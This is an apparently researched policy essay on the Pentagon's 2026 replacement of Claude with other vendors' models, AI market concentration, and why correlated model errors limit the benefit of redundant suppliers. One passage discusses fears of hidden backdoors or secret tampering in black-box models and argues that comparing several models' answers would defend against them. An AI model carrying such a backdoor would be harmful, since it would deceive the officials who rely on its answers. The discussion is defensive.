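During the legal dispute, the department had to remove Claude from its systems. In early March its chief information officer gave every component 180 days, until the start of September, to do so. *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) relayed reports that US forces were still using Claude in the war with Iran. On 17 March Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products used in those operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

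On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put AI on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Oracle joined a few hours later. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported that some of the companies were already under contract while others were still settling details, and that the announcements included no dates for the models' arrival and no payment figures. The department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude in June, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

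On 10 September Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved off Anthropic and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said the department had moved the work on Maven months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October the BBC reported that the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools (carried by Prensa Libre, 2026, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*). The removal took about seven months from the designation and overran the 180-day deadline by several weeks.

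| Date | Agreements | Main models on GenAI.mil | Models in classified work |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI | Gemini | Claude |
| May 2026 | Eight companies, without Anthropic | Gemini | Claude, awaiting replacement |
| September 2026 | The same eight | Gemini, ChatGPT, Grok | ChatGPT and Grok among the replacements, with about a tenth of the work still to move |

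The number of agreements was a poor measure of how many models the department could use. When it had four agreements, it had one model on each kind of network. It had agreements with eight companies months before most of their products were available to analysts. Eight companies also did not mean eight models, since Michael described Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as infrastructure companies. Three of the four developers from 2025 remained.

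The department also made the change under fairly favorable conditions. Anthropic had offered to help with the transition, and it could not switch off the copies of Claude already in place, so the department could keep using them while it installed the new models. If the department had found a serious security flaw in Claude and had to remove it overnight, its analysts might have had no frontier model for months. To avoid that gap, the department would have needed a second model already running on the same network and some users who knew how to work with it.

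The department's own systems and procedures were one cause of the delay. Scientific American reported that engineers had to remove each integration piece by piece, and that any replacement needed strict security reviews before it could be used on a classified system. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology who used to work in the Pentagon's policy office, called software changes there "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office takes "months and months and months".

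Habit may have been another cause, though the evidence for it is thinner. Each model fails in its own ways, as Scientific American pointed out, and people who have used one for months have to learn a new set of failures when they switch. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. But the official was complaining about GenAI.mil, which could not build agents or work inside an email inbox, so the comparison may be weak evidence of Claude's merits as a model. Michael, by contrast, said that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than either.

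### Why officials wanted several suppliers

One of Michael's reasons for the new policy is continuity. After the May agreements, he said it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner" and that the partner in question had not wanted to work on the department's terms. The year's events support this argument well.

In September he gave another reason, which he said would hold even if the dispute had never happened. He said the lead in AI changes every month or even every week, so a military tied to one model may be left with a supplier that has fallen behind. He also said that different models suit different missions. Rand Waldron, an Oracle executive, made a similar point to reporters in May, predicting that code generation, supply chains and targeting would not all use the same model. He said the department wanted to replace Anthropic with four model providers.

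These are good reasons to hold several contracts, but the last two could leave the department with less protection against error than might be expected from the number of suppliers. If every office moves to whichever model leads that month, most will share its mistakes. If each mission gets the model that suits it best, the department will use several models, but each question will go to only one. A targeting cell might use Grok and a logistics office ChatGPT, and neither would see the other's answers. The official with troops near her border would get one assessment, from the model her ministry considered best at interpreting troop movements.

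In the coverage of the migration, no official describes putting the same operational question to several models and comparing the answers. The closest example was the June testing, which was meant to choose a replacement. The department already tests each new version of Claude before approving it, and according to Anthropic's evidence the testers compare its behaviour with that of other models and of people. If the testers keep the answers, they could work out which questions several models get wrong. During the changeover, some classified systems ran Claude while others ran its replacements. Analysts could have asked both the same old intelligence questions, with the outcomes already known, but nobody has said publicly whether they did.

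One official's rule for staff shows how far ordinary practice is from using several models in parallel. The official, speaking anonymously to Vincent, described refusing to see any staff member whose work had not gone through AI "at least once". The official wanted staff to learn to use the tools, which is sensible. A diversity mandate for high-stakes analysis would need a stricter rule requiring staff to put the work through two different models and someone to read both answers.

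Kahn has made the best case that access to several models could improve judgement even without such a rule. She told DefenseScoop that users who can compare responses, accuracy and speed will learn faster and "start to appreciate that not all these systems work the same way". She also wants users trained to resist automation bias, the tendency to hand too much over to machines. An analyst who has seen two models give confident, incompatible answers is likely to trust the next confident answer less.

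Her argument is plausible, but it is a prediction, and nobody has reported measuring the effect in the department. It is more likely to hold for errors that only one model makes. Users who compare Grok and ChatGPT will notice when one misreads a map that the other reads correctly, but not when both make the same mistake. The department's wish to use the latest models may also limit the effect, because learning how a model fails takes time, and an office that changes models every few months will keep starting again.

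### Whether excluding a supplier narrows the field

Anthropic lost its place because of its terms of use. If the department buys only from companies that accept all lawful uses, its remaining suppliers will tend to have similar terms. The January memorandum put that condition in every AI contract, and in May the eight companies agreed to deploy their products for "lawful operational use". In her dissent, Henderson described the choice facing Anthropic's presumed replacement: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Suppliers that have seen this happen may never propose a restriction.

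Similar contract terms do not cause models to make the same mistakes. Anthropic's restrictions on the department were purely contractual, not built into Claude, and Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them. The terms may also differ slightly, since OpenAI reportedly agreed on a "safety layer" with the department, which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memorandum.

The exclusion certainly left the military with one fewer separately developed model. It removed Claude from all military use, including work unrelated to weapons or surveillance. An office that wanted a second opinion on a harvest forecast or a ceasefire proposal could no longer get one from Claude.

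It may also have made developers less candid with the department. In a January email Amodei wrote that his proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes". A buyer trying to avoid shared errors should want every developer to volunteer this kind of information. But a developer that finds its model unreliable at some military task now knows what happened to Anthropic when it asked for restrictions on similar grounds. In the San Francisco case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. They had an interest in the outcome, but the incentive they described is real.

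The military's reply is that elected governments and their commanders, not software companies, decide how to fight, within the law. Thayer wrote that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that the department must be able to make demands of a mission-critical provider. The argument is strong because, if every supplier could forbid the uses it disliked, an officer planning an operation would first have to check several companies' policies, which the companies could later change. Having to telephone a company for permission during an attack would be intolerable. Amodei, in his public statement of 26 February, accepted the general principle that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

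The reply justifies refusing Anthropic's contract terms, and neither Lin nor Anthropic disputed that the department could do so. It gives less support to removing Claude from all the department's systems. A vendor's restrictions amount to a veto only when the customer has no other vendor. If ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok had already been on the classified networks, the department could have kept Claude for analysis and used another model for anything that Anthropic's terms prohibited. The D.C. Circuit majority considered a narrower approach of this kind and held that Hegseth could reject it. In the majority's view, examining every possible use by every contractor would have brought "delay, expense, and uncertainty", and he was entitled to prefer "a clean break". That is a fair point about administration, particularly during a war, but the clean break also caused delay and expense, and more of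 both because the department had no other model in place.

The risk of tampering does not clearly favour excluding Anthropic either. In his memorandum, Michael warned of hidden biases and backdoors in a black box controlled by a hostile company. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the oral argument. But Google, OpenAI and xAI also train new versions of their models whose inner workings the department cannot fully inspect. The department can answer that only Anthropic had shown it might refuse a lawful request. Still, refusing openly is different from tampering in secret, and a company planning to tamper would have every reason to sign the contract. Comparing the remaining models' answers would protect the department against secret tampering better than the contract clause does.

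Anthropic's exclusion was not complete. The National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was reportedly using the company's new Mythos model for cyber work by the spring, and the government was still discussing further collaboration on Mythos when Lin ruled in August. Wanting the best available model conflicted with the decision to exclude its developer.

### Evidence from interested parties

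Most of the public information about the migration comes from interested parties. Michael is the source of the 90 percent figure and the claim that Maven's users prefer the new models. He also negotiated with Anthropic and wrote the memorandum that justified excluding it, so he had reason to say the change had "been great". In the remarks Vincent reported, Michael did not explain whether the figure was a share of systems, users or queries. Anthropic's account of what it can and cannot do to a deployed model comes from its own staff, but it is more credible because the government failed to rebut it in court.

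The department declined to discuss the details of the transition with Scientific American. In May, when it was unclear which of the eight companies already had authorisation for classified networks, its spokespeople did not answer DefenseScoop's request for more information. Secrecy also limits what outsiders can conclude about parallel use, since an intelligence unit could be comparing three models' answers every day without their knowledge.

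The Pentagon is also not a typical buyer. Few governments could attract eight large technology companies within ten weeks of a public fight with a supplier, and few have so many classified systems to change. A smaller ministry might replace a model in an afternoon, or might find no other company willing to supply it. The case shows that a government can hold four contracts and still depend on one model for its most important work. We don't know how often that happens elsewhere, and the public record contains no comparison of the mistakes that Claude and its replacements make on the same intelligence.

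## How many separate suppliers a government can choose from

For work that needs one of the best models, a US civilian agency can choose from three or four developers, and the US military can choose from three. A government elsewhere may have four, but the US government could restrict access to all of them at once. Three suppliers can give an official three opinions, but they are less separate than they look because rival developers rent computers from the same cloud providers, sometimes from each other, and share some investors.

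### Measuring concentration

A simple count gives a company with half the market the same weight as a company with a twentieth of it. Competition authorities usually weight firms by size with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* defines it as the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share. If four developers have 50, 30, 15 and 5 percent of a market, the index is 2,500 + 900 + 225 + 25 = 3,650. The index is 10,000 for a monopoly and close to zero for a market of many tiny firms.

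Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the effective number of firms, which is how many equal-sized firms would produce the same score. This market has four firms, but the effective number is about 2.7, and the smallest firm barely affects that result.

ProMarket's *An explainer on how market concentration is measured* (2024) mentions that economists sometimes write the shares as fractions. The index then runs from 0 to 1 and equals the probability that two dollars picked at random went to the same company. If two ministries bought separately and each picked a supplier at random, with odds equal to the market shares in the example, they would choose the same one 36.5 percent of the time.

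The Justice Department calls a market highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index exceeds 1,800. A market with five equal firms would score 2,000, so any market with five or fewer suppliers is highly concentrated by this standard. The department uses the threshold to judge mergers, and the threshold isn't much help to a buyer who wants to know whether three good models exist.

### What the market figures count

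The most detailed recent market shares come from *2026* (2026), a report by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. It covers what businesses spend on calling models from their own software. Anthropic's share of that spending rose from 40 to 55 percent in a year, while Google's fell from 21 to 9 percent. The effective number of developers therefore fell from about 3.5 to about 2.5. Menlo has an interest in Anthropic looking dominant, but revenue estimates also put Anthropic ahead. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at a reported $65 billion and OpenAI's at over $40 billion.

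You and Bye also cite an estimate of nearly $200 billion a year for the whole generative AI market. The two leaders have about half of that total, and the index could be anywhere from 1,460 to 3,710, depending on how the rest is divided. But a total that broad probably includes applications that run on the leaders' own models. The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%* gives the pair a much larger share because it counts only startups, which excludes Google. Under the US Department of Justice's merger guidance, *Guideline 1*, officials calculate shares within a "relevant market", and here the result depends heavily on which market is chosen.

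The ranking of developers changes again in surveys of customers. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reported that among 162 businesses, far fewer mainly used Anthropic's platform to build AI agents than used OpenAI's or Google's. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, used card and invoice payments handled by Ramp, an expense-management company, to estimate how many American businesses pay each developer. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* points out that Ramp's data leave out how much each business spends on AI or uses it.

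Squaring the published shares gives the index figures below. Some are ranges or limits because the sources do not list every smaller firm.

| Source and period | What it counts | Largest shares | Index | Effective number of firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, 2025 | Business spending on model access | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | 2,770–2,910 | About 3.5 |
| Menlo Ventures, 2026 | The same | Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31%, Google 9% | About 4,080 | About 2.5 |
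| You and Bye, August 2026 | Revenue in the whole generative AI market | Anthropic about 33%, OpenAI about 20% | 1,460–3,710 | 2.7–6.9 |
| Marshall, August 2026 | Main platform for building agents | OpenAI 33%, Google 24%, Anthropic 11% | At least 1,770 | At most 5.6 |
| Kharazian, October 2026 | US businesses that pay each developer | Anthropic 44.8%, OpenAI 40.6%, SpaceXAI 6.3% | None, because customers overlap | None |

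In Kharazian's data, only 56.8 percent of the businesses pay for any AI, so at least 28.6 percent, or about half of the paying customers, must pay both Anthropic and OpenAI. An earlier update, *Anthropic's breakout month*, put the overlap at 16 percent, up from 8 percent a year before, and offered two explanations. Businesses might be giving different tools to different teams, or they might be trying out a second vendor before settling on one. The continued growth favours the first explanation. Buying from two suppliers is therefore already ordinary commercial practice, and a government that did so would be following the market, though it need not use the two in parallel.

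### Contractors in front of the models

Government contract records are of limited help in counting AI suppliers, because they mostly name companies that don't develop frontier models. *Federal AI Spending in 2026* (Dawson, Denford and Desouza, 2026) found that Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC lead by total contract value, and none of them is a frontier developer. Palantir's Maven system ran on Claude until this year, but an outsider could not have learned that from a contract with Palantir.

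The same study found that 87 percent of vendors hold only one or two federal AI contracts. Dawson and colleagues consider this healthy because it leaves room for experiments and new entrants. But these vendors could all be building on one developer's model, like the weapons makers in Forethought's report, so an index calculated from these records would measure only competition among contractors.

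The Defense Department accounts for 98.9 percent of the $91.8 billion that federal AI contracts could eventually be worth, and Brookings' *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* counts only 28 of 441 agencies with any AI contract. Agencies have committed only about $7.2 billion so far. The two accounts give different starting points for 2024, $675 million and $355 million, and only the first fits the 966 percent rise that both give. The Pentagon's four 2025 agreements with frontier developers were worth at most $800 million together, less than 1 percent of the potential total. To find out how many models the government depends on, an auditor would have to ask each contractor which model its product uses.

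### Few developers at the frontier

High-stakes advice calls for capable models, and very few companies can make them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the previous record of 169. About a week later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched Claude Fable 5.2.

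Kharazian tracks spending on four frontier models, Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra, which together accounted for 69.5 percent of October's spending. Anthropic makes the first two and OpenAI the other two, so an office that used all four models would still rely on only two developers. Google is usually considered the third leading developer, and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which develops Grok, is the likeliest fourth.

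Cost keeps the number of suppliers small. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A university or a small ministry cannot afford that, but a company that already owns a lot of hardware can enter the market. Kharazian expects SpaceXAI to turn the contest between Anthropic and OpenAI into a three-way race, partly because of its "immense compute advantage".

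The order within the group changes quickly. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported that Anthropic first passed OpenAI in the share of businesses paying for its products in April, by 34.4 to 32.3 percent. By August, OpenAI was regaining ground in business spending, according to Chang's *OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum* (2026). In October, SpaceXAI gained 2.2 percentage points to reach 6.3 percent. But most of these changes are the same few companies overtaking each other, and Menlo's top three were the same in both years, in the same order.

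A government mandate that names its approved models will be out of date within months. Requiring models from two or three leading developers could last longer, though the government will need a body to decide which developers count as leading.

### Shared clouds, chips and investors

Few companies supply the computers that the models run on, too. According to Eyre's *Promoting Competition in Federal AI Procurement*, written in early 2024, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated cloud computing. Nvidia had 80 to 95 percent of the market for designing GPUs, the chips that do most AI calculation, and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominated the manufacture of the most advanced chips. An 80 percent share alone puts the index at 6,400 or more, which means fewer than 1.6 effective firms.

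Developers have since found some alternatives to Nvidia. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the prospectus for Anthropic's November share sale describes software that moves work between Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. This makes Anthropic less dependent on any one chip designer than Eyre's figures suggest, but not necessarily less dependent on TSMC.

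The commercial ties between these companies have become hard to follow. Amazon and Google together own about 28 percent of Anthropic, and they also rent it chips, resell its models and sell AI products that compete with it (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). Nvidia has a large stake too, according to Siegler (2026, *Big Tech's Anthropic Bonanza • Jensen's Path Back*). Sean (2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*) calculated from the amended prospectus that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion over the coming years, whether or not it uses the cloud capacity. This summer Amazon also completed a $50 billion investment in OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, for about 5 percent of the company, according to a Financial Times report cited by 张 (*500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*). A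 new contract in April had ended Microsoft's nearly exclusive hold on OpenAI's cloud business.

An agency that bought Claude and ChatGPT to have separate suppliers might find that both developers rent computing from Amazon and have Amazon as a shareholder. How much this matters depends on why the agency wanted two suppliers.

If the agency wanted continuity, shared suppliers are a serious weakness. A failure at a cloud that hosts both models could take away the agency's first and second choices at once. Eyre suggested that agencies contract with several cloud providers for this reason. A shortage of computing power could do similar damage more slowly, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its suppliers could put their own computing needs first. Anthropic has agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of capacity through 2029 from SpaceX, which owns the developer of Grok. Either side can cancel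 on 90 days' notice once initial periods end in early 2027, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). A competitor could then take back a large part of Anthropic's computing power in less time than the Pentagon needed to replace Claude.

An agency worried about tampering has somewhat more reason to worry about cloud providers than about investors. Someone who broke into a cloud that ran both models might be able to alter both, even though different companies had trained them. Investors have weaker means of influence. The Anthropic shares that Google bought for $10 billion in March were non-voting stock. Google and Amazon have also promised up to $35 billion more between them if Anthropic meets certain conditions, which gives them some bargaining power over its plans, but much less than they would need to decide how Claude answers a question about troops on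 a border.

Shared hardware has little effect on whether two models make the same mistakes. How a model identifies an invasion depends on its training data and how its developer trained it. Two models that learned from different material can therefore make different mistakes even when they run on the same chips in the same building, and running models on different continents may not prevent shared mistakes if they learned from the same material.

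Shared software is more of a concern. TBR's *Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir* describes FedStart, a programme through which Palantir handles federal security compliance for other vendors. This arrangement shouldn't affect a model's answers. But if one contractor's platform also selected the documents that reached every model, one bad selection would mislead them all, just as the official's doctored report would, even if she hadn't pasted anything in herself.

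### Who is left after the filters

A public buyer can't choose from the whole market. It may have to prefer domestic products, it needs models with security authorisation, and it and its suppliers must accept each other's terms. For high-stakes advice, it also wants near-frontier capability. A generous list of developers with that capability is Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. A stricter list might leave out SpaceXAI, which would lower each count below by one.

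All four are American, so the domestic preference doesn't reduce a US civilian agency's choice at this level. But after the president's order in February, GSA removed Anthropic from USAi.gov, its shared AI service for agencies, and from its schedule of government-wide contracts, according to Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). The State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services reportedly stopped using Claude. The Office of Personnel Management took Claude off its list of AI uses and added Grok and OpenAI's Codex. Yet SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that by May a number of federal agencies had adopted Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. A civilian agency can therefore count on three developers and may be able to get a fourth.

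The military can choose from three suppliers, because it still excludes Anthropic. The number may be lower for classified work, where officials have publicly described only ChatGPT and Grok in use. An office on a classified network may therefore have only two near-frontier models to compare, which is enough to reveal a disagreement but not to settle it by majority vote.

| Buyer | Near-frontier developers it can use | What could change the count |
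|---|---|---|
| US civilian agency | Google, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and in some agencies Anthropic | Court rulings and policy on Anthropic |
| US military | Google, OpenAI, SpaceXAI | A rehearing of Anthropic's case, or new authorisations for classified networks |
| Government of a US ally | Up to four, all American | A decision in Washington |

The exclusion could also have reduced everyone else's choice of suppliers. A later version of the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* noted that Anthropic might struggle to keep developing models if it lost much of its revenue or funding. That has not happened. By the end of July its annualised revenue was about seven times what it had been at the start of the year, and in November it sold shares to the public.

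### Governments outside the United States

An allied government depends on the US for access to American models, even though it can appear to have the widest choice because it has no reason to exclude Anthropic. The US government showed how little control such a buyer has in June 2026, when it moved to restrict foreign access to Mythos. *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, told Fortune the episode had woken people up to the risk of depending on a single entity. A ministry in Ottawa or Berlin with contracts for all four American models has four suppliers for catching errors but something closer to one for continuity, because the US government could cut off all four in the same week.

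According to Nolan, Cohere and the French company Mistral are among the only prominent developers of large models outside the United States and China. Those two countries hold about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power, which makes it hard for others to catch up. A Chinese supplier would protect a government against decisions made in Washington, but many American allies would reject one for fear of tampering.

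To avoid this risk, Cohere installs its models in the customer's own data centre, where it has no remote access and cannot withdraw them. Some governments may also run open-weight models themselves. Gomez wants democracies to concentrate their money on a few "champions" and share the results, and Cohere has agreed to buy the German developer Aleph Alpha as part of that plan. He obviously hopes Cohere will be one of the champions, but his point about revocation is sound, and the June restriction is better evidence for it than his own statements. His remedy would reduce diversity, though. Merging Cohere with Aleph Alpha would turn two developers into one, and if several allied governments funded the same champion, they would depend less on Washington but be more exposed to that champion's mistakes.

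Such a government might sensibly consult two American models in normal times and keep a third that it can run by itself. The third could be weaker, because its main purpose would be to keep working if the other two became unavailable. It might also occasionally catch something they both missed.

### What competition can do for the buyer

A government with only two or three suppliers can still get low prices and fast improvement if those companies compete hard, and there is good evidence that they do. Kharazian found that the average price of model use fell 21 percent in one month this autumn. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned that Anthropic's lead "could be fleeting" and called a winner-take-all market unlikely. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) cites estimates that the price of any given level of capability falls about tenfold a year. Falling prices help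 a mandate because the usual complaint against asking three models the same question is that it costs three times as much.

Small market shares don't matter much to such a buyer either. Gemini is as useful a second opinion with Google at 9 percent of business spending as it would be with Google at 55 percent. Market share matters more in the long run, because a developer without customers may eventually leave the market. Google can fund Gemini from its other businesses for as long as it likes. A smaller developer might need a government contract to stay in the market, which is a reasonable argument for buying from one even when its model is slightly worse.

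Competition among AI companies gives a government less assurance about error than about continuity. Nicolas describes critics of the companies who think that models are basically interchangeable, like oats or coal. If the critics are right, a government can easily switch suppliers and keep its service running. But if the models also make the same mistakes, a second model would not help the official with troops near her border catch the first one's errors. The critics' claim is about the level of expertise, and two models can be equally expert while making different mistakes. Still, companies that compete for the same customers have some reason to train for the same tasks, and Kharazian found that engineering teams account for 72 percent of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department. A model's success with programmers is almost no evidence of whether it misreads a military exercise.

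Market-share figures don't measure whether suppliers' models make different mistakes. Ten companies of equal size would produce a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 1,000 and an effective number of firms of ten, but if they all adapted one underlying model, their products could all inherit the same blind spots. Two companies of equal size would produce an index of 5,000, far into the range that worries competition authorities. If those two trained their models on different material by different methods, the official would probably still get better protection from them than from the ten. Finding out which case a real market resembles requires giving the models the same questions and comparing their wrong answers.

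## What theory says about redundancy when errors overlap

Three independent advisers who are each wrong on 10 percent of questions will all be wrong on one question in a thousand, because 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. If they vote on yes-or-no questions, the majority will be wrong 2.8 percent of the time. But multiplying the error rates is valid only if one adviser's mistake is no evidence that the others are mistaken too, and that isn't true when some questions are harder than others.

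Let each adviser miss 40 percent of the hardest fifth of the questions and 2.5 percent of the rest. Each is still wrong 10 percent of the time overall (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.025). They never talk to each other, and on any given question one adviser's mistake makes another's no more likely. On a hard question, though, all three fail with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4 percent. Since a fifth of the questions are hard, all three are wrong on about 1.3 percent of the total, which is thirteen times the independent figure. The more the errors concentrate on a few questions, the worse it gets:

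| Where each adviser's errors fall | A given pair both wrong | All three wrong | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of every kind of question | 1% | 0.1% | 2.8% |
| 40% of the hardest fifth, 2.5% of the rest | 3.25% | 1.3% | 7.2% |
| 82% of the hardest tenth, 2% of the rest | 6.8% | 5.5% | 9.3% |
| All of the hardest tenth, none of the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Every adviser in this table would score 90 percent on an accuracy test, so a buyer who compares only accuracy can't tell the rows apart.

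### Why separate development is not enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the general rule at NASA. They imagined all the programs that separate teams might write for one job. For each input, some proportion of those programs would fail, and that proportion, θ, measures how hard the input is. If two teams work independently, both programs fail on that input with probability θ². Averaging over all inputs gives

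probability that both fail = (average θ)² + variance of θ.

If failures were independent, separately built programs would fail together at the rate given by the first term alone. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. Otherwise it is positive, and the programs fail together more often than that. In the second row of the table, the first term is 1 percent and the variance adds 2.25 percentage points.

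Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain the result by pointing out that when one program fails on an unknown input, the input was probably hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too. For the advisers in the second row, learning that one was wrong raises the chance that another was wrong from 10 percent to 32.5 percent.

Even slight variation in how likely programs are to fail on different inputs can greatly reduce the benefit of redundancy. Eckhardt and Lee tried a distribution in which no program fails on 99 percent of inputs, and only one program in ten fails on the worst inputs. A majority vote of five programs then fails about 100 times less often than a single program, but would fail more than 100,000 times less often if failures were independent. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes seventeen programs, compared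 with five under independence. Eckhardt and Lee made up the distribution because almost no data existed, so the example shows how sensitive the result is to this variation but isn't evidence about any real system.

Adding voters also makes the right answer less likely to win on questions that more than half of the possible advisers would get wrong. As a panel grows, its error rate therefore approaches the share of questions that most advisers would get wrong. In the third row of the table that share is 10 percent, so a panel of thousands would do no better than one adviser and slightly worse than three. If there are no such questions, a vote beats a single adviser on average.

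Redundancy can still help when errors overlap. Littlewood and colleagues report that when Knight and Leveson examined every possible three-program team from their 27 student programs, majority voting was on average ten times more reliable than a single program. But some teams were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so a buyer who gets one particular team can't count on the average improvement.

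The model may also understate how often AI advisers fail together. It assumes that the teams worked independently and that their failures coincide only because some questions are harder than others. Developers who train on much of the same text, or on the output of each other's models, could share mistakes even on questions that are not especially hard.

### Different methods, different hard questions

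In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the same inputs are hard for everyone. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. They let each program come from its own methodology, such as a different programming language or testing regime, so that each method has its own set of hard inputs. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance, which measures how far the inputs that are hard for one method are also hard for the other:

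probability that both fail = (average θ for A) × (average θ for B) + covariance of the two.

Two advisers can fail together less often than independent ones would if each is strong where the other is weak, because the covariance between their errors is then negative. For example, adviser A might miss 40 percent of questions about military logistics, while adviser B misses 40 percent of questions about the rival's domestic politics, and each misses 2.5 percent of everything else. If each topic makes up a fifth of the questions, each adviser is wrong on 10 percent of questions overall, but both are wrong on only 0.44 percent. That figure would be 1 percent if their errors were independent and 3.25 percent if they shared a weak topic.

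Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify counting on a negative correlation in a real project. Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive correlation from Knight and Leveson's data and a negative one from another experiment, which the 2001 review describes as rather contrived. Using different methods can help even when the correlation isn't negative. If two methods are equally reliable but tend to fail on different questions, a mixed pair fails together less often, on average, than a pair built by one method. Littlewood and Miller also proved that a buyer who needs five versions and has three equally good methods should prefer a two-two-one split (AABBC) to a three-one-one split (AAABC), provided that one correct version is enough to save the system.

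For a diversity mandate, different methods therefore matter more than different company names. Five models from five companies could amount to only three distinct methods, or even one, if the companies used similar data and training recipes, while a single company could in principle supply two.

Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, applied both models to programs written by 14 language models. Pairing programs improved reliability, especially when they came from different kinds of source, but the gain depended on the task, the programming language and the settings used to generate the code. They concluded that language models are a cheap source of varied programs but do not remove the problem of correlated failures.

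A different method can still be a bad purchase if it is much less accurate. Suppose the official already has one adviser from the second row of the table. A second adviser of the same kind would be wrong together with it on 3.25 percent of questions. An adviser with independent errors that was wrong 40 percent of the time would be wrong together with it on 4 percent. To judge this trade-off, the buyer needs to know how often each method fails and on what. Littlewood and colleagues say that project managers seldom know this about their own methods.

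The result about spreading methods evenly doesn't carry over to majority voting. Suppose three topics each make up 5 percent of the questions. Adviser A is always wrong on the first two topics, B on the last two, and C on the first and last. Each adviser is wrong on 10 percent of questions, and they never all get the same question wrong. But on each of the three topics, two advisers are wrong, so the majority is wrong on 15 percent of questions. Three copies of adviser A would be wrong on only 10 percent. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for the best mix in a two-out-of-three vote that didn't depend on conditions nobody can check in practice.

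### Averaging estimates

Some questions have numbers for answers, such as how many troops are near the border, and the official might average the estimates she receives. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two advisers, then averaging n of them is as good as averaging this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The formula follows from a classical result in portfolio theory, which Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, restates for language models: the average of n estimates keeps a fraction ρ + (1 − ρ)/n of the error variance of one estimate. The (1 − ρ)/n part shrinks as the official adds advisers, but the ρ part never does. (This effective number has nothing to do with the effective number of firms, which depends on market shares.)

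Chen measured an average correlation of 0.46 between models from different developers on one mix of benchmarks. At that value, four suppliers are equivalent to 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.46), or about 1.7, independent ones. Ten are equivalent to 1.9, and the figure can't exceed 1/0.46, or about 2.2, however many suppliers there are. If one estimate of troop numbers is typically off by 10,000, the average of four independent estimates would be off by about 5,000. With a correlation of 0.46, the average of four would be off by about 7,700, and the average of an unlimited number by about 6,800. Reducing the correlation helps more than adding suppliers. Four suppliers with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 2.5 independent ones, which is more than any number of suppliers can provide at 0.46.

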